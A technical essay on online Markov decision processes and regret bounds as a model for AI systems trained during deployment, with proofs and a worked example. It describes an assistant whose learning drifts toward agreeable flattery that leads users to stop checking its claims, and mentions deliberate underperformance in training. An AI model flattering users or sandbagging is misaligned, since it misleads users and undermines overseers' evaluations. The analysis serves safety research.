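# Online Markov decision processes with adversarial losses as a model of AI deployment

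## Regret, Markov decision processes and the deployment question

An online Markov decision process (online MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, but the loss, which measures how bad the action is, may change arbitrarily from step to step. Learning theorists introduced the model in the 2000s to combine the theory of prediction on arbitrary data with the theory of planning. It is relevant to how much harm an AI model's mistakes do in the long run if its developer keeps training it after release and corrects mistakes as they appear.

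Some developers already train this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject, releasing new versions throughout the day. Cursor says most other providers release a new model every few months. It runs a similar loop for its coding agent, Composer, with user feedback arriving within an hour of an edit. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns during deployment from its users' implicit reactions. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that learning from deployment could gradually overwrite safety training, because continued training updates the same weights.

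Continued training has also been proposed as a source of safety. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), training copies of a model to argue against each other can cap the share of misaligned outputs, and continuing to train after release can maintain that cap. The argument assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform in training, and it is meant for low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage.

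Arguments of this kind rely on a theorem about regret, which says that a learner's average loss, compared with that of the best fixed alternative, goes to zero. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, regard a model that receives a stream of prompts and feedback and changes its behaviour in response as the situation online learning was designed for. But the simplest version of the theorem assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the problems it meets later. A coding agent that breaks the build on Monday works in a broken repository on Tuesday. The deployment question is whether the theorem still holds when the learner's choices have such effects.

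### The experts problem

The simplest version is the experts problem, in which a learner chooses one of N options, called experts, in each of T rounds. Each option then receives a loss between 0 and 1. The learner incurs the loss of the option it chose and also sees the losses of all the others, which is called full-information feedback. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single best option in hindsight.

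Regret compares the learner with the best option because no absolute target would be reachable. For example, if a coin flip decides each round which of two actions is right, every learner errs half the time on average. A learner that follows a predictable rule can't reach even the relative target, because an adversary (a source of losses that may be as unhelpful as possible) can work out which option the rule will pick next and make it fail. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that any deterministic learner can lose in all T rounds while the best of N options loses in at most T/N of them. The learner therefore has to randomise, so that the adversary may know its probabilities but not the outcome of the current draw.

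The standard solution is the weighted-majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth. Its randomised general form is called Hedge, which the survey *Online Learning* (2018) credits to Freund and Schapire's 1997 work. Each option starts with weight 1. In every round the learner picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, sees the losses, and multiplies each option's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η sets how sharply a loss reduces an option's weight.

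The proof is a few lines long, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives it in full. Let Φ be the sum of the weights, which starts at N.

- In a round where the learner's expected loss is L, the update multiplies Φ by at most exp(−ηL + η²). Heavy losses for the learner therefore mean a fast fall in Φ.
- After T rounds, Φ is at most N × exp(−η × learner's total + η²T).
- Φ is also at least the weight of the best single option, which is exp(−η × best option's total).

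Putting the last two together and taking logarithms gives

learner's total − best option's total ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

A more careful estimate of the first step replaces ηT with ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) then gives a regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the bound for choosing among the configurations of a language-model system. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) give a simpler proof of a bound twice as large, √(2T ln N). No algorithm can improve on √(T ln N) by more than a constant factor.

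Suppose a developer has ten candidate system prompts and 10,000 conversations ahead, and can find out for each conversation which of the ten would have failed. The learning rate is about 0.043, so each failure cuts a prompt's weight by about 4%, and a prompt with 100 more failures than another has about one seventy-third of its weight. The regret bound is 107 failures. If the best prompt fails 400 times, the learner can expect at most about 507 failures, or roughly one extra failure per hundred conversations. Over a million conversations the bound grows to 1,073, or roughly one extra failure per thousand. Increasing the candidates from ten to a thousand raises the bound for 10,000 conversations only from 107 to 186, because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

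Average regret goes to zero because T grows faster than √T. The proof requires no assumption about where the losses come from, so they need not follow a probability distribution or resemble earlier losses. This works because Φ is bounded from above and below. An adversary can hurt the learner only by assigning losses to options that hold a lot of weight, and each loss shrinks that weight. The total weight cannot fall below the weight of the best option, so either the learner stops losing much or the best option loses too.

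However, the guarantee only bounds the learner's loss relative to the comparator, the fixed alternative against which regret is measured. If all ten prompts fail half the time, the learner can also fail half the time and have zero regret. Low regret is therefore evidence of alignment in a deployed model only if at least one of the alternatives is aligned.

### Adding states

In planning problems, unlike in the experts problem, the loss of an option often depends on the learner's earlier choices. The usual model for planning problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a loss for each pair of state and action, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if it does not change over time.

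*Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) lets the losses of an MDP vary arbitrarily while the dynamics stay fixed. Its example is a long road trip on which the roads stay the same but traffic and road conditions keep changing, and the driver hears about them on the radio. The longer *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) adds examples from computing and operations research, including paging. A computer's fast memory has room for k out of N pages, and the state is the set of pages now in memory. With room for two pages out of four, there are six states. In each state the computer can make one of four swaps, with a loss of 1, or wait for the next request. A request for a page in memory adds no loss, and a request for a missing page adds a loss of 1. Nobody can foresee the requests, which enter the model through the losses,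 but the effect of a swap on the memory is always the same.

Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, set out the protocol in five steps. They and Even-Dar and colleagues write in terms of rewards; a loss is one minus the reward. In each step:

1. The adversary chooses a loss function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every state and action.
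2. The learner observes the current state.
3. The learner chooses an action.
4. The learner pays the loss for that state and action, and sees the entire loss function.
5. The dynamics produce the next state from the current state and the action.

The comparator is the best stationary policy in hindsight, run from the same starting point. It incurs losses in the states it would have reached, so this is policy regret. External regret instead evaluates the comparator in the states the learner visited.

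Running weighted majority with every policy as an expert is impractical for large problems, because A actions and S states give Aˢ deterministic policies. The toy paging problem has 15,625, and a problem with a hundred states and five actions has more than 10⁶⁹, too many for any computer to store their weights. The regret bound would also grow with the square root of the number of states. Even-Dar and colleagues' algorithm avoids both problems. Its average regret shrinks like 1/√T, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades, but not on the number of states.

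Yu and colleagues obtained a slower rate with a different algorithm, which keeps the same policy for longer and longer stretches. They also extended it to learners that see only the losses of the actions they take (bandit feedback). This is closer to deployment, where a user reacts only to the answer the model gives. They also showed that the adversary has to be oblivious, meaning that it fixes the losses without reacting to the learner's moves. In their three-state counterexample, the losses depend on the learner's previous move, and average regret stays above zero however long the process runs. The plain experts problem does not need this restriction.

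### Four deployments

Applying this to an AI system requires defining the steps, states, actions and losses. Four kinds of deployment cover most cases.

| Deployment | Step | State | Action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without memory | One reply | The current conversation so far | The reply | How bad the reply is, from 0 to 1 |
| Assistant that remembers its user | One reply | The conversation, the stored notes on the user, and the user's own beliefs and habits | The reply, and any note the assistant saves | As above, with the harm of a bad note falling on later steps |
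| Agent in a live workspace | One command, edit or message | Files, databases, open sessions, messages already sent | The command, edit or message | Failure or damage at that step |
| Sandboxed agent, wiped after each run | One command or edit | The contents of the sandbox and the record of the run | The command or edit | Failure at that step, or a score at the end of the run |

In all four, the policy is the current version of the model, and training replaces one policy with another. The comparator would be some fixed model that behaves well, such as an aligned model of equal ability.

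The first case is close to the experts problem if each whole conversation counts as one round, because hardly anything carries over between rounds except what a disappointed user does next. In the second, the assistant's advice changes the person who asks the next question, and no log records that part of the state. The third, the live workspace, is the setting Kim and colleagues have in mind, but their step is coarser than the one in the table, since each round is a whole task and the action is to choose a prompt and a set of model weights for it. Edited code stays in the workspace between tasks, so an agent that switches from configuration a to b meets different code from an agent that used b throughout. The fourth case involves similar work, but each run starts in a fresh copy of the sandbox.

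The paging computer arranges its memory before each request arrives, so the losses can encode an arbitrary sequence of requests. An assistant, by contrast, reads the request before it answers. The request is therefore part of the state, and the process that generates users' requests is part of the dynamics, which the theorem requires to be fixed. A developer can get around this by choosing a model version before each request, as one chooses among experts. The requests can then be arbitrary, provided that earlier answers don't influence them, but this condition may not hold for the second and third deployments.

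What happens without further assumptions is bad. Kim and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing configurations that starts without inside information, there is an environment with just two configurations and a persistent state in which the expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Half the time the first choice is wrong, and every later round pays for it. The online MDP theorem rules such environments out through assumptions that a deployment may or may not satisfy:

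1. Old actions lose their influence. Either the process mixes, so that after some number of steps (the mixing time, τ) the starting state hardly matters under any policy, or somebody resets the state. Paging itself strains this one, since a policy of always waiting leaves the memory as it was at the start forever. For processes that mix too slowly, Even-Dar and colleagues suggest competing only with the policies that mix fast enough.
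2. The learner knows the dynamics. With them it can calculate how a policy it never followed would have done. No developer has such a table for a user's state of mind.
3. The dynamics stay fixed. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) describes the bounds of Even-Dar and colleagues as results for a fixed and known transition model. Users learn, attackers adapt and vendors update their tools.
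4. Errors are recoverable. Mixing under every policy already implies this, because no single action can then leave a permanent mark. It needs a test of its own all the same: a workspace may recover from nearly everything an agent does in it and still contain one backup that the agent can delete.

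## Two meanings of regret when actions change later inputs

The online MDP theorem compares the learner with a policy that starts from the same state and then encounters the states its own actions lead to. Evaluating that policy in the situations the learner actually encountered would be easier, because the learner has a record of them. In the experts problem, both comparisons give the same number. When an assistant's answers change the person it talks to, one comparison can favor the learner while the other favors the policy.

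### The definitions

Let sₜ be the state the learner meets at step t, aₜ its action and ℓₜ the loss function of that step. Let π be the comparator, and let s′ₜ be the state π would have met at step t if it had chosen every action from the start. With sums over T steps, and every term an expected value,

external regret = Σ ℓₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ))

policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ)).

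The learner's own losses are the same in both lines, and only the comparator's states differ. Subtracting one line from the other gives

policy regret = external regret + [Σ ℓₜ(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Σ ℓₜ(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ))].

The bracket is the loss the comparator would have incurred in the learner's states, minus its loss in its own states. If actions do not affect later states, sₜ and s′ₜ have the same distribution, so the bracket is zero and the two regrets coincide. This covers the experts problem, which has only one state, and problems whose states change independently of the learner's actions, as the weather does.

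If actions affect later states, the bracket can grow in proportion to T, and a bound on external regret does not limit it. A learner can match the comparator in every state it visits and still visit worse states than the comparator would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an agent that has entered "Hell", a state where every action is equally bad. If the comparison uses only the agent's own states, the agent counts as successful from then on.

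The policy-regret formula uses the same ℓₜ in both sums. This is correct only if the losses would have been the same under π, which an oblivious adversary guarantees. The online MDP theorems bound policy regret under this condition, but the terminology varies between papers. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021) call these external-regret bounds, although the comparator follows its own path, and reserve "policy regret" for the case in which the losses also react to the learner.

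### Candid and agreeable answers

Suppose an assistant remembers its user, who is always in one of two states. In state G, the user checks the assistant's claims. In state B, the user has stopped checking, so mistakes go uncaught and every step incurs an extra loss of 0.5. The assistant can give a candid answer, with a loss of 0.2 because it may annoy the user, or an agreeable one, with a loss of 0.1. Candid answers tend to keep the user checking.

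| State | Answer | Loss | Chance that the next state is G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Candid | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| G | Agreeable | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | Agreeable | 0.6 | 0 |

In both states, the agreeable answer's loss is lower by 0.1. The loss function never changes, so the adversary has no effect in this example and the difficulty comes entirely from the dynamics.

Let g be the long-run share of time that the user of an always-candid assistant spends in G. This share stays constant from one step to the next, so g = 0.8g + 0.4(1 − g), which gives g = 2/3. The average loss is 0.2 for the answers plus 0.5 × 1/3 for the time spent in B, or about 0.367. The user of an always-agreeable assistant soon moves to B and never leaves, so the average loss is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

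If the user starts in G, the agreeable assistant has the lower expected loss after one answer, 0.1 against 0.2. The totals are level at 0.5 after two answers, and after three the candid assistant leads with 0.84 against 1.02. Over 1,000 answers the agreeable assistant's total loss is about 599. Candid answers in the same 1,000 situations would have lost 699, so the agreeable assistant's external regret against candour is −100. An assistant that had been candid from the start would have lost about 366, so policy regret is about 233, or 0.233 per step.

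Suppose a developer runs an ordinary experiment in which a coin flip picks the style of each answer. The user then spends a third of the time in G, and agreeable answers do better, with an average loss of 0.433 against 0.533 for candid ones. If the coin flip instead picks a style for each user and the assistant sticks to it, the candid style does better, with an average loss of 0.367 against 0.6. Randomising by answer estimates external regret, while randomising by user estimates policy regret, as long as the experiment runs long enough for users to change and they do not influence one another.

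No mix of the two styles makes both external regret and policy regret go to zero. The chance that the user is in G at the next step is the sum of two terms, 0.4 if the user is in G now and 0.4 if the answer is candid. If a share c of answers is candid, the user spends a share 2c/3 of the time in G, and the average loss is 0.6 − 0.233c. Per step, external regret against the always-agreeable policy is then 0.1c, and policy regret against the always-candid policy is 0.233(1 − c). A larger share of candid answers therefore lowers policy regret but raises external regret.

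### Where policy regret comes from

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the term policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In their model, which has no states, the loss in round t is a function fₜ of all the learner's actions so far, x₁ to xₜ. External regret compares the learner's loss with fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y), which replaces only the latest action with a fixed alternative y. Policy regret compares it with fₜ(y, …, y). Arora, Dekel and Tewari object that the external baseline describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another.

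Under this baseline, a learner can also get low external regret by driving up the losses of the alternatives instead of keeping its own losses down. In one published example, the adversary sets every loss to 1 after a certain action is taken. A learner that keeps repeating that action then loses 1 every round, but so would every alternative in those rounds, so its external regret stops growing. The always-agreeable assistant does something similar on a smaller scale. A candid answer has an average loss of 0.7 with the users the assistant has shaped, compared with 0.367 with users shaped by candour.

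They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the learner plays an action y in the first round with probability p > 0. From the second round on, every loss is 1 if the learner played y in the first round and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, while playing any other action throughout would have given a loss of zero. External regret is zero because all actions have the same loss after the first round. The environment that Kim and colleagues built for configurations of a language-model system works in much the same way.

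Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some adversaries with a short memory, every sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret, and every sequence with low policy regret has high external regret. So policy regret is not just a stricter version of external regret, and the assistant's dilemma is not peculiar to the numbers in that example. The conflict disappears in some games between two learners when each uses an algorithm that a few changed rounds would barely affect. Later work, such as *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), extends policy regret to games in which an opponent also influences the states.

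Arora, Dekel and Tewari also have a positive result for adversaries with bounded memory, where the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner repeats each chosen action for a batch of rounds and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses are what they would have been if the learner had always played that action, so earlier actions distort at most m rounds per batch. Longer batches reduce this distortion but give the algorithm fewer updates, and the best batch length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, later work showed that this rate is the best possible under bandit feedback.

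The method needs many answers before its guarantee is useful. In the candid/agreeable example, the effect of the user's starting state shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with each answer. About 1% is left after five answers, so a memory of m = 5 is a fair approximation. For a million answers in two styles, the method keeps each style for about 47 answers at a time, and the leading term of the bound is about 128,000, or 0.13 per answer. The two assistants differ by 0.233 per answer, so this is enough to tell candour from flattery. For 10,000 answers the same term is 0.59 per answer, far more than that difference, so the guarantee would allow flattering the user throughout.

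### What the state contributes

The batch method learns the effect of repeating an action only by repeating it. An online MDP removes this need by assuming that past actions affect the future only through the current state, so the loss fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) simplifies to ℓₜ(sₜ, xₜ).

A run of 20 answers can combine candid and agreeable ones in over a million ways, but all that matters about the run is whether the user is now in G. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that treating each m-step history as its own state would require exponentially many states. In a companion paper, *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, they mention that an MDP can even represent an adversary that reacts, provided that the adversary is a finite-state machine driven by the learner's actions. The adversary's memory then becomes part of the MDP's state.

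If the learner also knows the dynamics, it can calculate where the comparator would be. For an always-candid assistant, the probability of finding the user in G is 1 at the first step, then 0.8, 0.72 and 0.688, each calculated from the one before using the transition probabilities. At the third step, the learner can calculate that candour would have an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.34, even if nobody has ever given this user a candid answer. Even-Dar and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by de Farias and Megiddo, in which the past affects the present in an unknown way and a learner cannot evaluate an expert without following it. Their algorithm also uses Q-values, which account for each action's later effects, so it can favour a candid answer despite its higher immediate loss.

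*Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, by Neu, György and colleagues, assumes that the environment has two parts. The first has states, and the learner's actions move it between them with known probabilities. The second may be arbitrarily complicated and is not modeled, but it affects only the rewards, and the learner's actions do not affect it. Their examples include production planning, where prices depend on outside factors that are hard to model. In an example from Even-Dar and colleagues, a shop manager decides how many items to order in each period. The stock is the state, and the price and the cost of storage may change arbitrarily.

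### Influence that no state records

The shop also shows how the split can fail. The manager can count the stock, but a customer who finds an empty shelf may not come back, and the stock count doesn't show this. The manager's orders then affect later demand, which was supposed to be independent of them.

A deployed model's actions can change its later inputs in many ways that its logs don't record. An assistant's answers may change which questions its user thinks to ask, and an agent's messages may change what colleagues expect of one another.

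Suppose the developer in the example does not know whether users check claims and treats the choice of style as an experts problem with two options. The losses of both options sometimes jump by 0.5 for no visible reason, which the experts theorem allows. Hedge chooses the style for 10,000 answers, using the learning rate that the theorem recommends (0.0235), and receives the losses of both options each time. Since the loss of the agreeable answer is always lower by 0.1, the probability of a candid answer falls from one half to about 9% after 1,000 answers and to below 1% after 2,000. Hedge answers candidly about 295 times in total. Its external regret is about 29, within the bound of 59, but its policy regret is about 2,260. The developer would see the average loss rise from roughly 0.48 to 0.6 and could easily attribute the rise to harder questions.

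One reply is to put everything into the state, for instance by defining it as the entire record of a user's conversations. The past then affects the future only through the state, at least to the extent that the record determines how the user will react. But this state never repeats, and Plaut and colleagues remark that a real-world agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. To calculate the comparator's path, the developer would need to know how this user would have responded to a year of conversations that never took place.

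A better reply is that the state can be approximate. Suppose the modelled state predicts the average loss of every policy, including the learner's own changing one, to within an error ε. The true policy regret per step is then at most 2ε higher than the regret calculated in the model. More data does not shrink this error, so its size matters. In the example, an ε of 0.12 would hide the entire difference between the two assistants. I think the disagreement comes down to whether anyone can show that ε is small. A developer can use the logs to test predictions for policies that have run, but not for the aligned comparator, because a developer who had that model would deploy it.

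How serious this problem is depends on the deployment. A developer can copy a sandbox and run another policy in the copy to observe the comparator's states directly. In a live workspace, the developer can copy the files and databases but not the colleagues who have read the agent's messages. Nor can the developer copy the user of an assistant with memory.

If nobody can calculate or reproduce the comparator's states, the second sum in the policy-regret formula is unknown, and a learner cannot aim to keep policy regret small. The developer can still run different policies on separate groups of users for long stretches, which works if each policy's influence stays within its group. It can also use external regret and claim that an aligned model would have done no better in the situations the deployed model met. For a chat assistant without memory, this is close to the claim required for a safety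 argument. For an assistant whose user stopped checking its answers a year ago, the claim can be true even though the average loss is 0.6 and would have been 0.367 if the assistant had been candid from the start.

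## How a √T bound is proved when the dynamics are known and mix

With known dynamics, a learner can keep policy regret small without computing the path of any comparator policy. Even-Dar and colleagues do this with MDP-E, which runs a separate experts algorithm in every state. Each one chooses only among the actions in its own state, so a problem with a hundred states needs a hundred small learners instead of one learner with an expert for every policy. Each small learner needs a signal that includes an action's effects on later states.

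The theorem for MDP-E assumes fixed and known dynamics, full-information feedback and an oblivious adversary. It also assumes mixing, meaning that under any fixed policy, the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of at least e every τ steps.

### The algorithm

Let πₜ be the learner's policy at step t. Let Lₜ(π) be the average loss per step that a policy π would have in the long run if the loss function of step t, ℓₜ, stayed in force forever. The Q-value Qₜ(s, a) is the total extra loss, compared with Lₜ(πₜ) at every step, from taking action a in state s and following πₜ afterwards. Q-values satisfy the recurrence

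Qₜ(s, a) = ℓₜ(s, a) − Lₜ(πₜ) + average of Qₜ(s′, πₜ) over the next state s′,

where Qₜ(s′, πₜ) is the average Q-value of the actions that πₜ takes in s′. This is a system of linear equations, one for each pair of state and action, and a learner that knows the dynamics can solve it. The solution is unique except that one can add the same constant to every Q-value, which makes no difference to the algorithm.

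Even-Dar and colleagues write in terms of rewards. In terms of losses, with Hedge as the experts algorithm, MDP-E works as follows:

1. In every state, give each action a weight of 1.
2. At step t, choose an action in the current state with probability proportional to its weight there. The probabilities in all the states together form the policy πₜ.
3. Observe the loss function ℓₜ.
4. Calculate the Q-values of πₜ under ℓₜ.
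5. In every state, visited or not, multiply the weight of each action a by exp(−η Qₜ(s, a)). Return to step 2.

The update does not depend on the learner's state, so, as Neu and colleagues point out, the sequence of policies would be the same if the learner had passed through different states. They contrast the update with Boltzmann exploration, a common rule in reinforcement learning that chooses actions according to the latest estimate of the optimal policy's Q-values. MDP-E instead adds up the Q-values of the policy it was using at each past step, so one unusual loss function changes the policy only slightly.

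### Immediate losses and Q-values

In the example of the assistant that remembers its user, suppose the assistant is currently always agreeable, with an average loss of 0.6. Having a user in state G, who still checks, saves 0.5 at the current step. The user is still in G at the next step with probability 0.4, then with probability 0.16, and so on, so the total saving is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.833. The recurrence gives these Q-values:

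| State | Answer | Loss | Q-value under the always-agreeable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Candid | 0.2 | −1.067 |
| G | Agreeable | 0.1 | −0.833 |
| B | Candid | 0.7 | −0.233 |
| B | Agreeable | 0.6 | 0 |

In both states the candid answer has a higher loss, by 0.1, but it raises the chance that the user checks the next answer by 0.4. This reduces the expected later loss by 0.4 × 0.833 = 0.333, so the candid answer's Q-value is lower by 0.233.

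An experts algorithm that receives immediate losses therefore learns to flatter. Hedge did so in the earlier calculation, and its policy regret was about 2,260 over 10,000 answers. If Hedge receives Q-values instead, with the same learning rate of 0.0235, its probability of giving a candid answer rises from one half to 94% after 500 answers and above 99% after 1,000. Its policy regret against the always-candid policy falls to about 30, while its external regret against the always-agreeable policy rises to about 990.

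The Q-value of candour in the table describes one candid answer followed by agreeable answers forever, which is a strange way to evaluate a policy of permanent candour. Yet the difference of 0.233 exactly equals the difference between the two policies' average losses, 0.6 and 0.367, and this is not a coincidence.

### The performance-difference lemma

Let π be the comparator and let d(s) be the share of time it spends in state s in the long run, which is called its stationary distribution. The performance-difference lemma, which Even-Dar and colleagues adapt from Kakade's doctoral thesis, is

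Lₜ(πₜ) − Lₜ(π) = Σₛ d(s) [Qₜ(s, πₜ) − Qₜ(s, π)].

The left side compares two policies that each run forever. The right side compares single actions, each followed by the learner's policy πₜ, and averages the differences over the states the comparator visits.

The proof averages both sides of the recurrence over a state s drawn from d and an action a drawn from π.

- The left side becomes Σ d(s) Qₜ(s, π).
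- The average of ℓₜ(s, a) is Lₜ(π), by the definition of average loss.
- The next state s′ also has distribution d, because d is stationary under π. The last term of the recurrence therefore becomes Σ d(s) Qₜ(s, πₜ).

This gives Σ d(s) Qₜ(s, π) = Lₜ(π) − Lₜ(πₜ) + Σ d(s) Qₜ(s, πₜ), and moving the terms around gives the lemma.

The weights d(s) matter when the comparator's advantage differs between states. For example, under a policy that is candid only with a user who has stopped checking, the next state is G with probability 0.4 whatever the current state. This policy therefore spends 40% of its time in G and 60% in B, and its average loss is 0.46. Compared with the always-agreeable policy, whose average loss is 0.6, it has no advantage in G and an advantage of 0.233 in B. The lemma gives 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14, which matches the difference in average loss, 0.6 − 0.46. Weighting by the always-agreeable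 policy's states instead would give 0.233, which is too large, because under that policy the user is always in B in the long run.

The lemma requires the dynamics to be fixed, so that each policy has a stationary distribution and a long-run average, but the learner does not have to know the dynamics.

### Regret in every state

The comparator's stationary distribution is the same at every step, because it depends on the dynamics and not on the losses. Summing the lemma over T steps therefore lets the sum over steps move inside:

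Σₜ [Lₜ(πₜ) − Lₜ(π)] = Σₛ d(s) Σₜ [Qₜ(s, πₜ) − Qₜ(s, π)].

For each state, the inner sum is the regret of that state's experts algorithm against the comparator's choice there, with Q-values as losses, so the experts theorem bounds it. The Q-values depend on the learner's policy, and therefore on its earlier updates, but the theorem holds however the losses are generated. If the regret is small in every state, any weighted average of it over states is also small, so MDP-E does not need to know the comparator or its stationary distribution.

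The experts bound depends on the size of the losses, and the proof first uses the mixing assumption here, to limit that size. If a policy starts in an arbitrary state, its state distribution after k steps differs from the stationary one by at most 2e^(−k/τ), summed in absolute value over all states. The expected loss at that step therefore differs from the long-run average by at most the same amount, and these differences add up to at most 2(τ + 1) over all steps. A Q-value also allows one arbitrary action at the start, which adds at most 1, so Neu and colleagues obtain a bound of 2τ + 3 on its absolute value. Even-Dar and colleagues use 3τ. Without mixing there might be no bound, because one bad action could keep causing losses forever.

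With Hedge in every state, the total regret so far is at most

(ln A)/η + η(2τ + 3)²T/2,

where A is the number of actions. Knowledge of the dynamics and full-information feedback enter because the learner has to calculate Q-values in every state, including states it has not visited.

Even-Dar and colleagues call this the idealised setting because the sum uses Lₜ(πₜ), as if the learner incurred each policy's long-run average loss as soon as it adopted that policy.

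### Slow change of the policy

A new policy begins in the states that the old policy produced. If an assistant that has always been agreeable becomes candid, its first answers go to a user who has stopped checking. The expected losses of its answers are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.42, and then approach 0.367. The total excess over 0.367 is about 0.56, which the assistant makes up within three answers. But a learner that kept switching policies could incur this kind of excess loss repeatedly.

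Hedge avoids this without modification, because a small learning rate η makes its policy change slowly. If every Q-value is at most 2τ + 3 in absolute value, the absolute changes in the action probabilities in any state sum to at most ε = η(2τ + 3) per step. It remains to bound how far the learner's actual state distribution is from the stationary distribution of its current policy.

- One step under the current policy shrinks this gap by a factor of e^(−1/τ), by the mixing assumption.
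- The policy then changes by at most ε. Its stationary distribution moves by at most (τ + 1)ε, so the gap may grow by that amount.
- The gap is at most 2 at the start. Repeating the two steps above shows that at step t it is at most 2e^(−(t−1)/τ) + (τ + 1)²ε.

The factor (τ + 1)² combines two effects of slow mixing. A small change of policy can move the stationary distribution far, and the learner's state distribution also takes a long time to catch up. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the learner's expected loss at each step differs from Lₜ(πₜ) by at most the gap between these two distributions. Over T steps, this adds at most 2(τ + 1) + (τ + 1)²(2τ + 3)ηT to the regret. The comparator also starts away from its stationary distribution, but its policy never changes, so this adds at most another 2(τ + 1).

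The proof also relies on the adversary being oblivious. The state distribution gives the learner's expected loss only if the adversary's choice of loss function does not depend on the learner's actual state. An adversary that watched the learner could raise the loss in whichever state the learner was about to enter, and an average over all states would miss this. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore track expected losses rather than a single trajectory, which they say would make the adversary too powerful.

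*Online learning with dynamics* (Bhatia and Sridharan, 2020) gives a more general analysis that also has a term for the lag. It bounds policy regret by the sum of two terms. The first measures how rich the set of policies is, and the second, the lag term, measures the difference between a policy's current loss and the loss it would have had if the learner had used it from the beginning. The paper proves that both terms are necessary for a large class of problems, so the lag term is not just a by-product of the proof for MDP-E. The argument recovers known bounds for online MDPs, but it shows only that a good learner exists, without constructing one.

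### The bound and its constants

Adding everything together gives

policy regret ≤ 4(τ + 1) + (ln A)/η + η(2τ + 3)(2τ² + 6τ + 5)T/2.

A large learning rate reduces the second term, because the learner finds good actions sooner. It increases the third, which includes the cost of changing policy. With the best η, Neu and colleagues obtain

policy regret ≤ 4(τ + 1) + √(2T(2τ + 3)(2τ² + 6τ + 5) ln A).

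Even-Dar and colleagues state their own theorem in terms of average reward. For every stationary policy and every sequence of reward functions, the average reward of MDP-E is lower than the policy's by at most

4τ²√(ln A / T) + √(3τ ln A / T) + 4τ/T.

The first term comes from lag, the second from the regret of the experts algorithms, and the third from the starting states. The second term can't be right. It comes from assuming that an experts algorithm with gains between 0 and M has regret of at most √(TM ln A). Converting the gains from dollars to cents makes both gains and regret a hundred times larger, but it makes this bound only ten times larger. For large numbers of steps and actions, the best possible regret is about M√(T ln A / 2), which exceeds √(TM ln A) whenever M is above 2. In the theorem, M is 3τ and τ is at least 1, so the assumption always fails there.

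The conference paper that Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2004 has M outside the square root, and its theorem has 3τ√(ln A / T) as the second term. The square root of 3τ first appears in the 2009 journal version. Neu and colleagues do not mention it when they list the mistakes in the 2009 proof, but their own proof scales regret with the full range of the Q-values and so avoids it. The mistakes they do list are these:

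- Q-values can be negative, while the assumption about experts algorithms covers only gains between 0 and M.
- The mixing bound counts one step of forgetting too many.
- The allowed change of policy per step should grow with the range of the Q-values, and therefore with τ.

The corrections don't change the √T rate. A corrected second term is of order τ√(ln A / T), which is still smaller than the first term unless τ is close to 1. Neu and colleagues get a better leading term than the original, with τ^(3/2) in place of τ², because they choose the learning rate to balance the extra loss from lag against the regret of the experts algorithms.

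How much these differences matter shows in the example. The slowest-mixing policy there is candid with users who check and agreeable with the rest, and it gives τ ≈ 4.48. The three published theorems then guarantee the following policy regret per answer:

| Theorem | Leading term for large τ | 10,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues, 2004 | 8τ²√(ln A / T) | 1.45 | 0.145 |
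| Even-Dar and colleagues, 2009 | 4τ²√(ln A / T) | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Neu and colleagues | 2.8τ^(3/2)√(ln A / T) | 0.35 | 0.035 |

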